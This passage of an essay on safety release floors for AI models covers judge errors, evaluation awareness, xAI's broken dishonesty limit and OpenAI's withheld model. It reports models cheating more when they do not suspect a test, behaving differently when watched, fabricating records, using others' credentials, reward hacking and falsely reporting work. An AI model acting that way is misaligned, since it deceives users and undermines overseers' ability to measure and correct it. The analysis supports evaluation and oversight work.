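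The developer can only estimate these error rates, so the cutoff has to be stricter still. Suppose the first judge rates 5,000 answers, and its error rates are estimated from 100 sycophantic and 400 non-sycophantic answers that people labeled. Feng and colleagues' formula lowers the cutoff from 6.85% to about 5.4%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 3%. The developer would do slightly better to ignore the judge and have people label 500 random answers, because the cutoff would then be about 3.4%. A judge helps only if it is accurate enough and the developer knows how accurate it is. Most of the uncertainty here comes from the false-alarm rate, because most answers are not sycophantic. If people labeled 4,000 non-sycophantic answers instead of 400, the cutoff would rise to the equivalent of a true rate of about 4%.

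These corrections depend on the judge making the same errors on the new model's answers as on the labeled ones. A developer should not assume this if it trained the new model against the same judge.

### Prompts unlike real use

Test writers tend to choose difficult prompts, which are useful for finding failures but poor at predicting how often users will encounter them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested an alternative at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed this, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model would reply badly in real use.

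Williams and colleagues checked the simulation's forecasts against what happened after several releases. When the real rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's set of challenging prompts. Its forecasts of exact rates were weaker, and for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model, which was 21 times as common in use as predicted. The researchers think the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, some of which engineers could fix.

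For a floor on a common behavior such as sycophancy, a simulation like this would probably be better evidence than a fixed set of hard questions. But it replays only one reply at a time. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic research paper warning that single-prompt tests may miss how models behave as a conversation develops. For example, a model might correct a user twice and then give in the third time.

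### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would make the result misleading. Researchers call this ability to recognize tests "evaluation awareness". In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models ranked them correctly 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the results show what the models can recognize, but not how often they think about it unprompted. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between test and real prompts in all six models it studied.

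Whether a model recognizes a test matters for a floor only if recognition changes its behavior, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that reducing models' awareness of a test increased covert harmful behavior. An informal experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) had a similar result. On a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated at nearly the same rate in both cases.

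OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in a safety test with their behavior in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The test measured whether models respected warnings. Models that correctly guessed this succeeded 61% of the time, while those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded 23% of the time. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose did. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but the result suggests that a developer can't correct for awareness by adjusting every score by a fixed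 amount, because it may not know whether the score is too high or too low.

Suppose a model recognizes 60% of the prompts in a sycophancy test as test prompts, and is sycophantic on 2% of those and 8% of the rest. Its overall rate is 4.4%, which is low enough to pass with 5,000 prompts. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real conversations and otherwise behaves the same, its rate in use will be 7.4%. A developer should therefore report the rate separately for prompts that the model did not appear to recognize, and treat a large gap as a reason not to pass the model. The gap could have another cause, such as the unrecognized prompts being harder, so the developer should also run the same prompts with and without a line that identifies them as a test.

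Companies do not always publish what outsiders would need to judge whether a model meets the floor. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped at least one of Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company did not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

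Replaying real conversations helps, since Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as often in the replays as in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also describes adversarial audits. Infobae reports that these audits have caught models fabricating records and using other people's credentials. They can show that a model misbehaves, but they can't supply a rate to compare with a floor, because the auditors deliberately look for the worst cases.

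Sometimes a test produces no usable score. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested Astra before its release, concluded that because of the model's awareness of being tested, low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence" either way. If a developer has to show compliance, it should treat such a result like any other missing score.

### Can a warning serve as a floor?

An impression that a model is "slightly off", like the testers' warning about GPT-4o, can't be a floor because it doesn't specify how far off a model may be. Vague promises by managers have the same problem. When Astra launched, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised not to accept a loss of ability to monitor models "beyond a certain level", but Transformer could not find out what that level was.

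A warning can still have a definite effect if it stops the release until someone has measured the problem. The procedure might be:

1. Before testing starts, the developer names the testers who may raise a warning.
2. A tester who raises one submits at least three conversations that show the problem. The release then stops for up to ten working days.
3. Staff who did not train the model write a test for the problem and set a maximum rate before they see the new model's results.
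4. The result decides. If they can't write an adequate test in time, two reviewers from outside the launch team read a random sample of conversations and give a written decision.
5. The developer publishes the warning and its outcome when it releases the model.

The test can be simple. Testers could read 100 pairs of replies, each pair containing both models' replies to the same prompt, and pick the more flattering reply without knowing which model wrote it. If the models were equally flattering, there would be only about a 3% chance of testers picking the new model's reply 60 or more times.

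Under this procedure, a warning keeps the release on hold until the test or the reviewers clear it, so managers can't ignore the warning. Because testers have to supply examples and the hold has a deadline, they can't use a warning to block a model indefinitely. The developer should allow only one hold for each problem, or a tester could keep resetting the deadline. It should not punish testers for warnings that turn out to be wrong, because testers would then report only the problems they were sure of.

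The weak point is publication, because the developer controls what it publishes about itself. OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo is a partial template for fixing this. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish its reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. A tester's spoken doubts could therefore go unreported, which is a good reason to require warnings in writing and to give outside assessors the file.

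## How published floors have held: xAI, OpenAI and others

A published floor lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it released. xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops Grok, published a limit on lying for its models in August 2025, then released models that exceeded it. OpenAI has not published a number for its own floor, but in September 2026 it held back a model that fell below it.

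### xAI's limit of one in two

In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark had to be below 1 in 2. xAI also listed sycophancy among the behaviors it might measure but set no limit on it.

xAI set the honesty limit to reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system. It called the exact scenarios speculative but thought deception and sycophancy could make them more likely. It gave no reason for choosing a limit of 1 in 2 over, say, 1 in 5. MASK deliberately puts models under pressure, so a model that lies on half of its questions would probably lie less often in ordinary use. xAI wrote that its models did not show high levels of such behavior in real-world settings, but it published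 no figures to support this.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the framework. (A model card, or system card, is a developer's report on a model and its test results.) Grok 4 had a dishonesty rate of 43%, so it met the limit with 7 points to spare. It was also already in use. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described its launch the month before. The matching dates don't prove that xAI chose the limit to fit Grok 4's score, but the limit put no pressure on xAI to improve the model it already had.

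The framework also included an exception for some types of release whose expected benefits, xAI wrote, "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Its example was a model that could help hackers but would help defenders more if released only to trusted parties. That example is reasonable, but xAI did not limit the exception to similar cases, set a minimum benefit or time limit, or name anyone who had to approve its use. Read broadly, the exception makes the floor another factor to weigh, because a useful enough model could exceed the limit and still be released.

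### A coding model at 71.9%

Six days later, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which covers a model for coding agents, programs that let a model read files, edit them and run commands. The model's dishonesty rate on MASK was 71.9%. The lower bound for 1,000 questions is about 69.6%, so sampling error can't explain why the rate was above 50%.

xAI acknowledged that the rate was higher than Grok 4's but did not mention the limit. It suggested that its safety training was partly responsible, because the training teaches the model to answer every request that doesn't clearly aim at a prohibited activity. It gave two reasons for thinking the model safe to release:

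- It did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the MASK results did "not currently pose serious concerns".
- The model had weaker hazardous capabilities than Grok 4. On Cybench, the set of hacking problems, it solved 22.5%, compared with Grok 4's 43%.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, calls the 50% limit "comically bad" and criticizes xAI for never directly acknowledging that it broke the limit. It dismisses the card's reasons as excuses and questions how an analysis of loss-of-control risks could leave out coding agents.

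xAI's first reason has some force if the concern is how many users a model deceives. Grok Code Fast 1 lied about 1.7 times as often as Grok 4 in the test. If requests that tempt a model to lie were less than 60% as common in its traffic as in Grok 4's, it would tell fewer lies per request overall. But xAI gave no estimate of how people would use the model, and it conceded in the same card that they could use it for general chat.

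The reason is much weaker for the risk the limit was supposed to address. A coding agent works through many steps with little supervision, and its user often relies on the agent's account of what it did. An agent that falsely reports a successful repair is a more serious problem for control than a chatbot that writes a misleading press release. MASK does not directly test for false reports of this kind, so 71.9% is poor evidence about them either way.

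The company later built a more suitable test. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published under the name SpaceXAI, which xAI now also uses, includes an internal benchmark that compares an agent's claims about its work with the state of the files. Grok 4.5 scored 84%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 65% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 59%, where higher scores mean fewer false claims. SpaceXAI ran these comparisons itself, so they need independent confirmation. It set no minimum score. If xAI had thought in August 2025 that MASK was the wrong test for coding models, it could have written a separate floor for them, based on a test like this one, before it had a model to release.

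### One line of text

The next result above the limit attracted less attention. xAI offered Grok 4 Fast in two modes, one that reasons before answering and one that replies immediately. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published in September, reports a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without.

It also tested a short addition to the system prompt that told the model to "answer factual questions truthfully and do not mislead the user" and to remind users of the truth if they asked for incorrect information. The rate fell sharply to 21% with reasoning. Without reasoning it fell to 54%, which would still have exceeded the limit.

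xAI did not include this instruction in the prompt it deployed. It recommended instead that developers who were particularly concerned about truthfulness add one themselves and keep reasoning on. This is hard to square with the framework, in which xAI wrote that it directly instructs its models not to deceive users. It is also hard to square with an earlier passage of the same card, which lists an honesty instruction among the measures already in place. Nearly the same sentence appears in the Grok 4 card, so xAI may have copied it without updating it.

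xAI may have had a reason to leave the instruction out, such as a loss of usefulness in fiction or role-play, but it did not give one. With a limit of 50%, it also had little incentive to take the reasoning mode from 47% to 21%, since both rates pass.

The framework did not specify whether the limit applied to each mode or to the model as a whole. If xAI pooled the two modes, Grok 4 Fast would pass only when the faster one handled fewer than about 19% of requests. A developer that offers several modes should test each against the floor, because users of the faster mode don't benefit from the other mode's honesty.

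### Grok 4.1 and the cost of having no margin

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, presents a model with "more natural, fluid dialogue". Its dishonesty rate was 49% with reasoning and 46% without. Sycophancy, which xAI measured by suggesting wrong answers to the model, rose much more sharply:

| Model | Dishonesty rate | Sycophancy rate | Below the limit of 50% for dishonesty? |
|---|---|---|---|
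| Grok 4 | 43% | 7% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | Not tested | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | 10% | Yes, narrowly |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | 13% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | 19% | Too close to tell |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | 23% | Yes |

On 1,000 questions, a model has to score about 47.4% or lower to show that its true rate is below 50%. A model whose true rate was exactly 50% would score 49% or lower about 27% of the time. For a score of 49% to show compliance, xAI would have needed about 6,800 questions. Grok 4.1's reasoning mode therefore passes only if the burden of proof is on whoever claims a breach, and xAI had not specified who bears it.

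The rise from Grok 4's 43% is easier to establish. If the two models were equally dishonest, a gap of 6 points in either direction would appear less than 1% of the time. Grok 4.1's reasoning mode used most of the margin that Grok 4 had left under the limit. The floor-and-weights rule allows this when a developer doesn't tie its floors to the current model.

xAI's own account was more favorable. It credited honesty training with making Grok 4.1 lie less often, and it made a similar claim about sycophancy. Both claims could be true if xAI was comparing Grok 4.1 with a version that had not had this training. Compared with Grok 4, which the card lists in the next column, Grok 4.1 was more dishonest and about three times as sycophantic.

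Nothing in the framework prevented the increase in sycophancy. A 15% limit would have blocked both modes of Grok 4.1 but allowed Grok 4 and both modes of Grok 4 Fast. OpenAI had withdrawn its sycophantic GPT-4o update seven months earlier, and xAI cited that episode in its framework, so xAI knew that an update meant to make conversation more pleasant could have this effect. The card doesn't show that the new dialogue style caused the increase.

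On 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) published a successor to the framework, written to comply with California's law on frontier AI. The new document kept the limit of 1 in 2 and the exception for expected benefits, and made named staff responsible for periodic audits. It still set no limit on sycophancy and did not explain the two results above 50%.

### When the test changes

xAI kept the same limit for the next release but changed the test. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 27% on a "modified version" of MASK but does not describe the modification. xAI compared this with Grok 4's 43%, the same figure as in the original card, and concluded that the new model was significantly more honest. That may be true, but the change in the test could account for some or all of the 16-point improvement.

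Grok 4.20 also has a mode in which several agents work on a request together. xAI gave no MASK score for this mode because the test has to replace the system prompt, which interferes with the agents' instructions. The technical difficulty is real, but the framework in force made a MASK score below 50% a condition of deployment. A developer could write a version of the test that works with several agents, or announce an exception. If it does neither, the mode hasn't met the condition.

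The card's sycophancy results depend heavily on the test used. When a user suggested a wrong answer, Grok 4.20 changed its answer 4% of the time, compared with 7% for Grok 4. In a second test, xAI took real conversations and added opposite opinions, so that one user believed in aliens and another did not. The model's replies to the two users differed substantially in 35% of the pairs, almost the same as Grok 4's 36%. A floor would therefore have shown an improvement only if it was based on the first test.

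In a framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) replaced both numbers with a general condition that it will release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin. The decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. xAI refers to risk tiers but gives no figures for them. The new conditions are stricter in one respect, because they no longer mention expected benefits that could outweigh a risk. But nobody outside xAI can use them to work out whether a model with a given dishonesty rate should pass.

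The next model, Grok 4.5, came within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its launch on 8 July, along with Musk's description of it as "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors. SpaceXAI still measured the model's honesty but no longer treated the result as a floor. In the model card, dated 14 July, it reported a dishonesty rate of 0.67% and called it "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

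The fall from 49% to 0.67% in eight months is too large to take at face value. SpaceXAI used a test called MASK-Rectified, which does not count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The correction has a sound basis, because an actor who speaks a villain's lines is not trying to make anyone believe them. But many MASK prompts ask the model to write on someone else's behalf. If a judge treats a press officer's false statement as role-play, it does not count as a lie, even though it still deceives the people who read it.

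The published scores are not enough to tell how much of the fall was real. SpaceXAI could have settled this by grading Grok 4.5 under both the old and new grading, or by regrading Grok 4.1's old answers. If 480 of the roughly 490 lies that Grok 4.1 told with reasoning were role-play, its rate under the new grading would be about 1%, and Grok 4.5 would be hardly any more honest. If only 100 were role-play, Grok 4.1's rate would be 39%, and Grok 4.5 would be much more honest.

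A change in grading this large also requires a new limit. The old limit of 50% would have been almost meaningless on MASK-Rectified, the test xAI was by then using, because Grok 4.5 could have lied 70 times as often and still passed. This counts against the suspicion that xAI dropped the limit to let a bad score through.

SpaceXAI did use the same test for its two latest models. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) reports that the dishonesty rate rose from 0.67% to 1.90% and sycophancy from 0.01% to 0.04%. The share of self-harm conversations that the model handled badly rose from 0.50% to 0.84%, while the success rate of standard attempts to get around its safeguards fell from 0.73% to 0.04%. SpaceXAI does not say how many questions are in MASK-Rectified, the dishonesty test. If there are about 1,000, lies increased from 7 to 19, which is probably a real change. If there are 300, they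 increased from 2 to 6, which could easily be chance.

Both rates are low, and a sensible floor might well permit them. But the card has no pass mark for honesty or sycophancy, so a reader can't tell how high either rate could go before SpaceXAI would hold a model back. SpaceXAI also corrected its MASK result five days after first publishing the card, and xAI had earlier admitted that previous cards described a multilingual refusal test when it had tested only in English. Any developer can make such mistakes, so a release rule should require someone to check the scores before the decision and should specify what happens if a later correction puts a released model below the floor.

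### OpenAI's unpublished bar

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra looks much more like the use of a floor. The model was better at hard tasks, but it did worse on deception and on doing only what it was authorized to do. A weighted sum could have favored releasing it. OpenAI held it back in September 2026, saying in a statement reported by CBS News that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI may have set limits on deception and unauthorized actions in advance and found that the model exceeded them. Or its managers may have weighed all the results together and decided that the gains were not worth the risk, in which case they might have released a slightly more capable model with the same faults. The word "bar" suggests that OpenAI set limits in advance, but outsiders can't tell without a number or a description of the test. They also can't check whether the next model meets the same bar or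 a lower one.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model before it, even though Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Models like Astra write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of deception or other misbehavior. Jakub Pachocki's promise to limit declines in monitorability resembles a floor, but because the level is not public, OpenAI could describe this decline, and the next one, as within the limit.

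Monitoring was especially valuable for Astra because Apollo Research had found the model's low rates of misbehavior to be weak evidence. If test scores can't establish that a model is honest, its developer has more need to read its reasoning, which may show whether it behaved well only because it suspected a test. Losing monitorability therefore weakens the evidence that a model meets each of the other floors.

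OpenAI could turn Pachocki's promise into a measurable floor. Staff could collect 500 cases in which a model is known to have misbehaved and measure how many a monitor detects from the model's reasoning alone. With a floor of 80%, the model would pass if the monitor detected at least 400. The cases would have to include misbehavior that the model tried to hide, because a monitor that detects only unconcealed misbehavior would give false reassurance.

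Other developers have also mostly avoided pass marks for honesty. Anthropic set no maximum for sycophancy in personal guidance, and the thresholds that METR compared mostly concern severe risks.

### Does publishing a number make a floor hold?

xAI's limit on lying was in force from August 2025 to June 2026. In that time the company published cards for eight versions of its models, counting each mode separately. Two were above the limit, one was too close to call, and one had no score. Three were below it on the original test, and one was below it on a modified test. None of the cards compares its score with the limit.

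This record may understate how effective the limit was, because a model that xAI rejected for lying would have no model card. But xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which the limit clearly should have stopped.

xAI's other number fared better. In Grok 4.1's tests, its filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biology and none for restricted chemistry, although it missed 20% and 12% when the requests included text designed to get past it. With every safeguard on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests and 96.7% of chemistry ones, and Grok 4.6 refused them all. These tests may not be the one that xAI named in its framework, but for direct requests the results are all consistent with answering fewer than 1 in 20. xAI could meet this limit by adding a filter to a finished model. It had no comparable way to remove lies, so meeting the honesty limit could mean retraining or delaying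 a release. A company is more likely to keep a floor that is cheap to meet, which makes a record of compliance less impressive than it sounds.

The two companies' records suggest that a numerical limit isn't what makes a floor hold. xAI released a model 22 points over its limit, while OpenAI withheld a model it could have sold even though it had not published a number. The comparison is weak because it rests on a single withheld model, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite a decline it had said it would limit. It probably matters more whether the people who decide on a release are prepared to give it up.

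Because xAI had published a number, the critic on LessWrong needed only two public documents to show that the company had exceeded its own limit. Nobody can do the same for GPT-6 Astra, because there is no published limit to compare with its results. But a developer that publishes a strict floor and misses it looks worse than one that publishes nothing, which gives cautious managers a reason to choose a lenient number, as xAI did, or none.

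A developer that won't publish its floors could give them to an outside evaluator in writing before testing begins. It would specify the test and its version, the modes covered, the maximum rate for each mode, and who has to prove what. After the release decision, the evaluator would say publicly whether the model had met the floors and whether the developer had changed them since submitting them. For GPT-6.1 Astra, this would have shown whether OpenAI applied a limit it had already set, even if the number stayed private.

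## Raising, holding and lowering a floor

A developer sometimes has a good reason to change a floor. Better training can make an honesty score of 85 easy to reach, or an audit can find mistakes in the test. But a developer can also lower a floor because a model it wants to release fell below that floor. xAI replaced its limit on lying with a general judgment after ten months. Outsiders can judge a change like that more easily if the developer has said in advance how it will update its floors.

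### Four update rules

The simplest rule keeps the floor fixed. A second requires each new model to be no worse than the last release, and a third requires it to be no worse than the best release so far. A fourth raises the floor on dates the developer announces in advance.

The table applies these rules to the five-model example, where the current model scores 88 for honesty and 93 for non-sycophancy. It assumes that an older release scored 91 for honesty and that the schedule adds two points to each floor in the second year.

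| Update rule | Honesty floor | Non-sycophancy floor | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 85 | 90 | B |
| No worse than the last release | 88 | 93 | A |
| No worse than the best so far | 91 | 93 | D |
| Scheduled rise, second year | 87 | 92 | A |

The second rule excludes B, which scores 86 and 91, and selects A. The third rule leaves only D, which is less useful than the current model. The developer can't fall back on the current model either, because its honesty score of 88 is now too low.

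The second and third rules usually give the same result, because if every release has to be at least as honest as the one before, the latest is also the most honest since the rule began. They differ if a model from before then was more honest, or if the developer has used an override or allows a margin.

A margin can be worth having. Model N from the earlier example is one point worse than A on each safety measure, but its weighted score is 4.4 points higher. After releasing A, a developer could release N with a one-point margin, but not without a margin.

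### How tolerated losses add up

If the developer measures the one-point margin from the last release, the score can drop by a point at every update without breaking the rule. Five such drops take A's honesty score from 90 to 85, and lies rise from 100 to 150 per thousand test requests. If the developer instead measures the margin from a fixed baseline of 90, the second update fails because its score of 88 is below the minimum of 89.

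A strict statistical test slows this decline but does not stop it. A developer that has to show that an update loses less than one point will rarely pass a model that is really a full point worse. If the test uses enough prompts, the developer will usually pass a model that is half a point worse, and ten such updates also add up to a five-point loss.

Clinical statisticians call this problem biocreep. When a proven treatment exists, giving patients a placebo is often unethical, so researchers test whether a new drug is non-inferior to the existing one. D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003), in *Non-inferiority trials*, describe how a slightly inferior drug can become the comparator for the next trial, and how repeating this can lead to a comparator that is no better than a placebo. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives the example of four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%,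 30% and 40% less effective than the original. It also explains that when 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the two groups look more alike, which can raise the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug from 2.5% to as much as 10%.

An imperfect judge can hide differences between models in the same way. If it flags 80% of lies and 3% of honest answers, a real 1.3-percentage-point increase in lying looks like a 1-point increase.

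Biocreep is a risk, but it does not always happen. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated sequences of one placebo trial followed by ten non-inferiority trials. Each new drug had to keep at least half the effect of the drug it was tested against. When a drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial, an ineffective drug was approved in at most 6% of the sequences in any setting. When the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily, the figure reached 16.3%. In the worst case, where the analysis also ignored uncertainty about the older drug's effect, it was 48%.

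The quality of the new drugs also mattered. In many simulated sequences, the standard treatment improved at some steps and worsened at others, so the losses did not accumulate. A developer that chooses models by weighted score can't count on this, because the most useful model may also be the least honest. In the five-model example, a two-point margin below the current model would admit B, which is exactly two points worse on both safety measures, and B would then win on usefulness.

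Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, studied the margins in 174 real trials. In their main scenario, which assumed that 69% of new treatments were less effective than the standard ones, the margins would have reduced that share to an average of 52% among accepted treatments. If only half of the new treatments had been less effective, the share would have fallen to 36%. A margin therefore protects less when most candidates are worse, as they might be if a developer has trained heavily on user approval.

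### Choosing a baseline that does not slip

D'Agostino and colleagues recommend always comparing a new drug with the best existing one. They report that the US Food and Drug Administration also became stricter about margins because of biocreep. In trials of drugs for infections, it once accepted margins of up to 20 percentage points when cure rates were low, but later favored 10 points. Narrower margins require more patients. If both drugs cure 70% of patients, reducing the margin from 15 points to 10 raises the number needed from about 400 to about 900. An AI developer would also need a larger test for a narrower margin, but adding prompts costs much less than adding patients.

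*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparator's original placebo trials. Researchers can't repeat an old trial under its original conditions, but a developer that has kept an old model has a simpler option. It can run that model on today's questions alongside the new one, which shows whether scores have changed because the models differ or because the questions do.

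Retesting also helps prevent a lucky high score from setting the floor. Suppose a developer has tested ten models on 1,000 questions each, and every model's true honesty score is 90. The highest measured score will typically be about 91.5. If that becomes the floor, an eleventh model that is just as honest has about a one-in-eleven chance of passing. Retesting the top-scoring model on new questions would remove most of this error.

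A developer can combine two of the rules. It could keep a fixed floor of 85, based on the harm it will tolerate, and also require each model to score within one point of the best release so far. The one-point limit prevents a slow decline toward 85. The fixed floor blocks a model with an honesty score of 82, even if every earlier release scored lower.

### When good results raise the next target

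Any rule that ties future floors to past scores can discourage good scores. Economists studied this problem in centrally planned economies. A factory with a target of 100 tons might be able to produce 120. If it does, the planner may raise next year's target to 120, and the managers could then lose their bonuses after a single breakdown. To avoid that risk, they may prefer to produce 102 tons every year.

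Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes the use of current results in setting future targets as almost universal in economic planning. The factory has to weigh a better reward now against a harder target later. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, model the problem as a game over two periods:

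1. The planner offers a payment scheme without knowing whether the firm is efficient.
2. The firm, which does know, chooses how much to produce.
3. The planner uses that output to judge how efficient the firm is and sets a new scheme.
4. The firm produces again.

An efficient firm can gain by producing as little as an inefficient one in the first period, because the planner will then offer it easier terms in the second. To discourage this, the planner may have to pay more for each extra unit in the first period than would be best if there were only one period. The planner would do at least as well by committing at the start to its payment schemes for both periods, because it could commit to the ones it would have chosen anyway. Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners don't. The firm might not believe the promise, a new planner might not honor it, and a detailed plan for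 every situation would be expensive to write.

The evidence on whether people hold back to avoid higher targets is mixed. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment that found substantial ratchet effects without competition in the labor market and almost none with it. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2024) used nine annual surveys of managers. Targets rose after good results, but managers who had done well found their next targets easier to meet. This pattern was clearer where long-term commitments were more credible. A higher target discourages effort only if it takes away most of the benefit of improving.

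The theory does not apply very well to a developer that sets its own floor. No outside planner is trying to find out what the developer can do, and the developer can relax the floor if it proves too strict. The developer also has a reason to release an unusually honest model, because honesty above the floor counts toward the weighted score.

The theory fits better inside a company. Suppose a safety team sets the floor and a training team's bonus depends on meeting it. If the training team can reach 94 with great effort and 90 with ordinary effort, a rule based on the best release so far gives it a reason to stop at 90. The same could happen if a regulator set one company's floor from that company's own results. The team could switch to working on coding once the model reached 90, without making the model lie more.

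A scheduled rise avoids the problem because the next floor does not depend on the last score. If next year's floor will be 87 regardless of this year's score, a team loses nothing by reaching 94 now. But the developer has to predict how fast honesty can improve, and it may get the schedule wrong.

### Selten's aspiration adaptation theory

In 1962, the economist Reinhard Selten and Heinz Sauermann introduced aspiration adaptation theory, a more flexible account of how targets change when people pursue several goals and have no common scale for comparing them. The chooser sets a target for each goal, as Simon's chooser does, and ranks the goals by urgency. If some option meets every target, the chooser raises the most urgent target that can go up. If none does, the chooser lowers a particular target, called the retreat variable. Targets move one step at a time.

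In the five-model example, suppose the targets start at 85 for honesty, 90 for non-sycophancy and 70 for usefulness, in that order of urgency, and each step raises one target by two points. The developer can raise honesty to 89, because A still meets all three targets, but not to 91, because only D is honest enough and its usefulness is too low. The developer then raises non-sycophancy to 94 and usefulness to 72, after which no further step is possible. The developer ends up with A without using any weights.

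If the developer then dropped A over a serious security flaw, no remaining model would meet all three targets. With usefulness as the retreat variable, the developer would lower the usefulness target to 66 and choose D. If honesty were the retreat variable, the developer would lower the honesty target whenever good models were scarce, and that target would no longer work as a floor.

The theory describes how people behave and does not recommend a policy. In laboratory tests, people mostly changed their targets as it predicts, and those who kept to their goals tended to do better. The second result is only a correlation, and doing well also makes goals easier to keep. A developer can still apply half of the theory to its safety floors by raising them when models meet them easily. When models don't meet them easily, it can lower its target for usefulness but leave the floors where they are.

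### Japan's Top Runner program

Japan has used a rising standard of this kind for energy efficiency since 1998. It had set efficiency standards for appliances since 1980, but it seldom revised them and set them mostly by negotiating with manufacturers, and they did not improve efficiency enough. Under the Top Runner program, the government instead bases standards on the most efficient product on the market and how much further the technology could improve. According to the International Energy Agency's page *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC*, the 2010 standards for small room air conditioners were 3 to 4% above the best products of 2005. Manufacturers have three to ten years to meet a standard after the government sets it, according to an APEC presentation on the program.

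The first results beat the forecasts. The table uses figures from ECCJ's *Top Runner Program Outcomes* (2006), published by the Energy Conservation Center, Japan.

| Product | Period | Forecast improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Televisions | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Video recorders | 1997–2003 | 58.7% | 73.6% |
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |

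Across 13 product groups, improvement was expected to be 35% and reached 48%, according to bigEE, an energy efficiency information service. The government then set new targets. Refrigerators improved by another 43.0% from 2005 to 2010, according to an ECCJ briefing. In 2022 the government again updated the standards for wall-mounted air conditioners, with targets for 2027 and 2029. The program now covers 31 kinds of product, according to the IEA.

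These figures don't show how much of the improvement the program caused, because manufacturers might have made better refrigerators anyway. Beating the forecast by 25 percentage points could mean that the target was too easy. But the results are evidence against the worry that companies will hold back improvements whenever good products lead to stricter standards. The standard depends on the best product from any manufacturer, so one company can't keep it low by holding back while its rivals improve. Japan also labels products to show how well they meet the standard, which gives efficient ones an advantage in shops.

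Unlike a release floor, the program's standard applies to the average across the products a manufacturer sells in a category (IEA, *Top Runner Programme*). A company can therefore keep selling an inefficient refrigerator if its other models make up for it. For AI models, the same approach would let a developer offset a dishonest model with an honest one that has different users.

A developer could set targets the way Japan does and apply them to every model. If the best comparable model scores 92 for honesty today and researchers expect a gain of two points, the developer could announce a floor of 94 that takes effect in three years. Until then it would keep the floor at 85, perhaps raising it to 90 halfway through.

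### A law against backsliding

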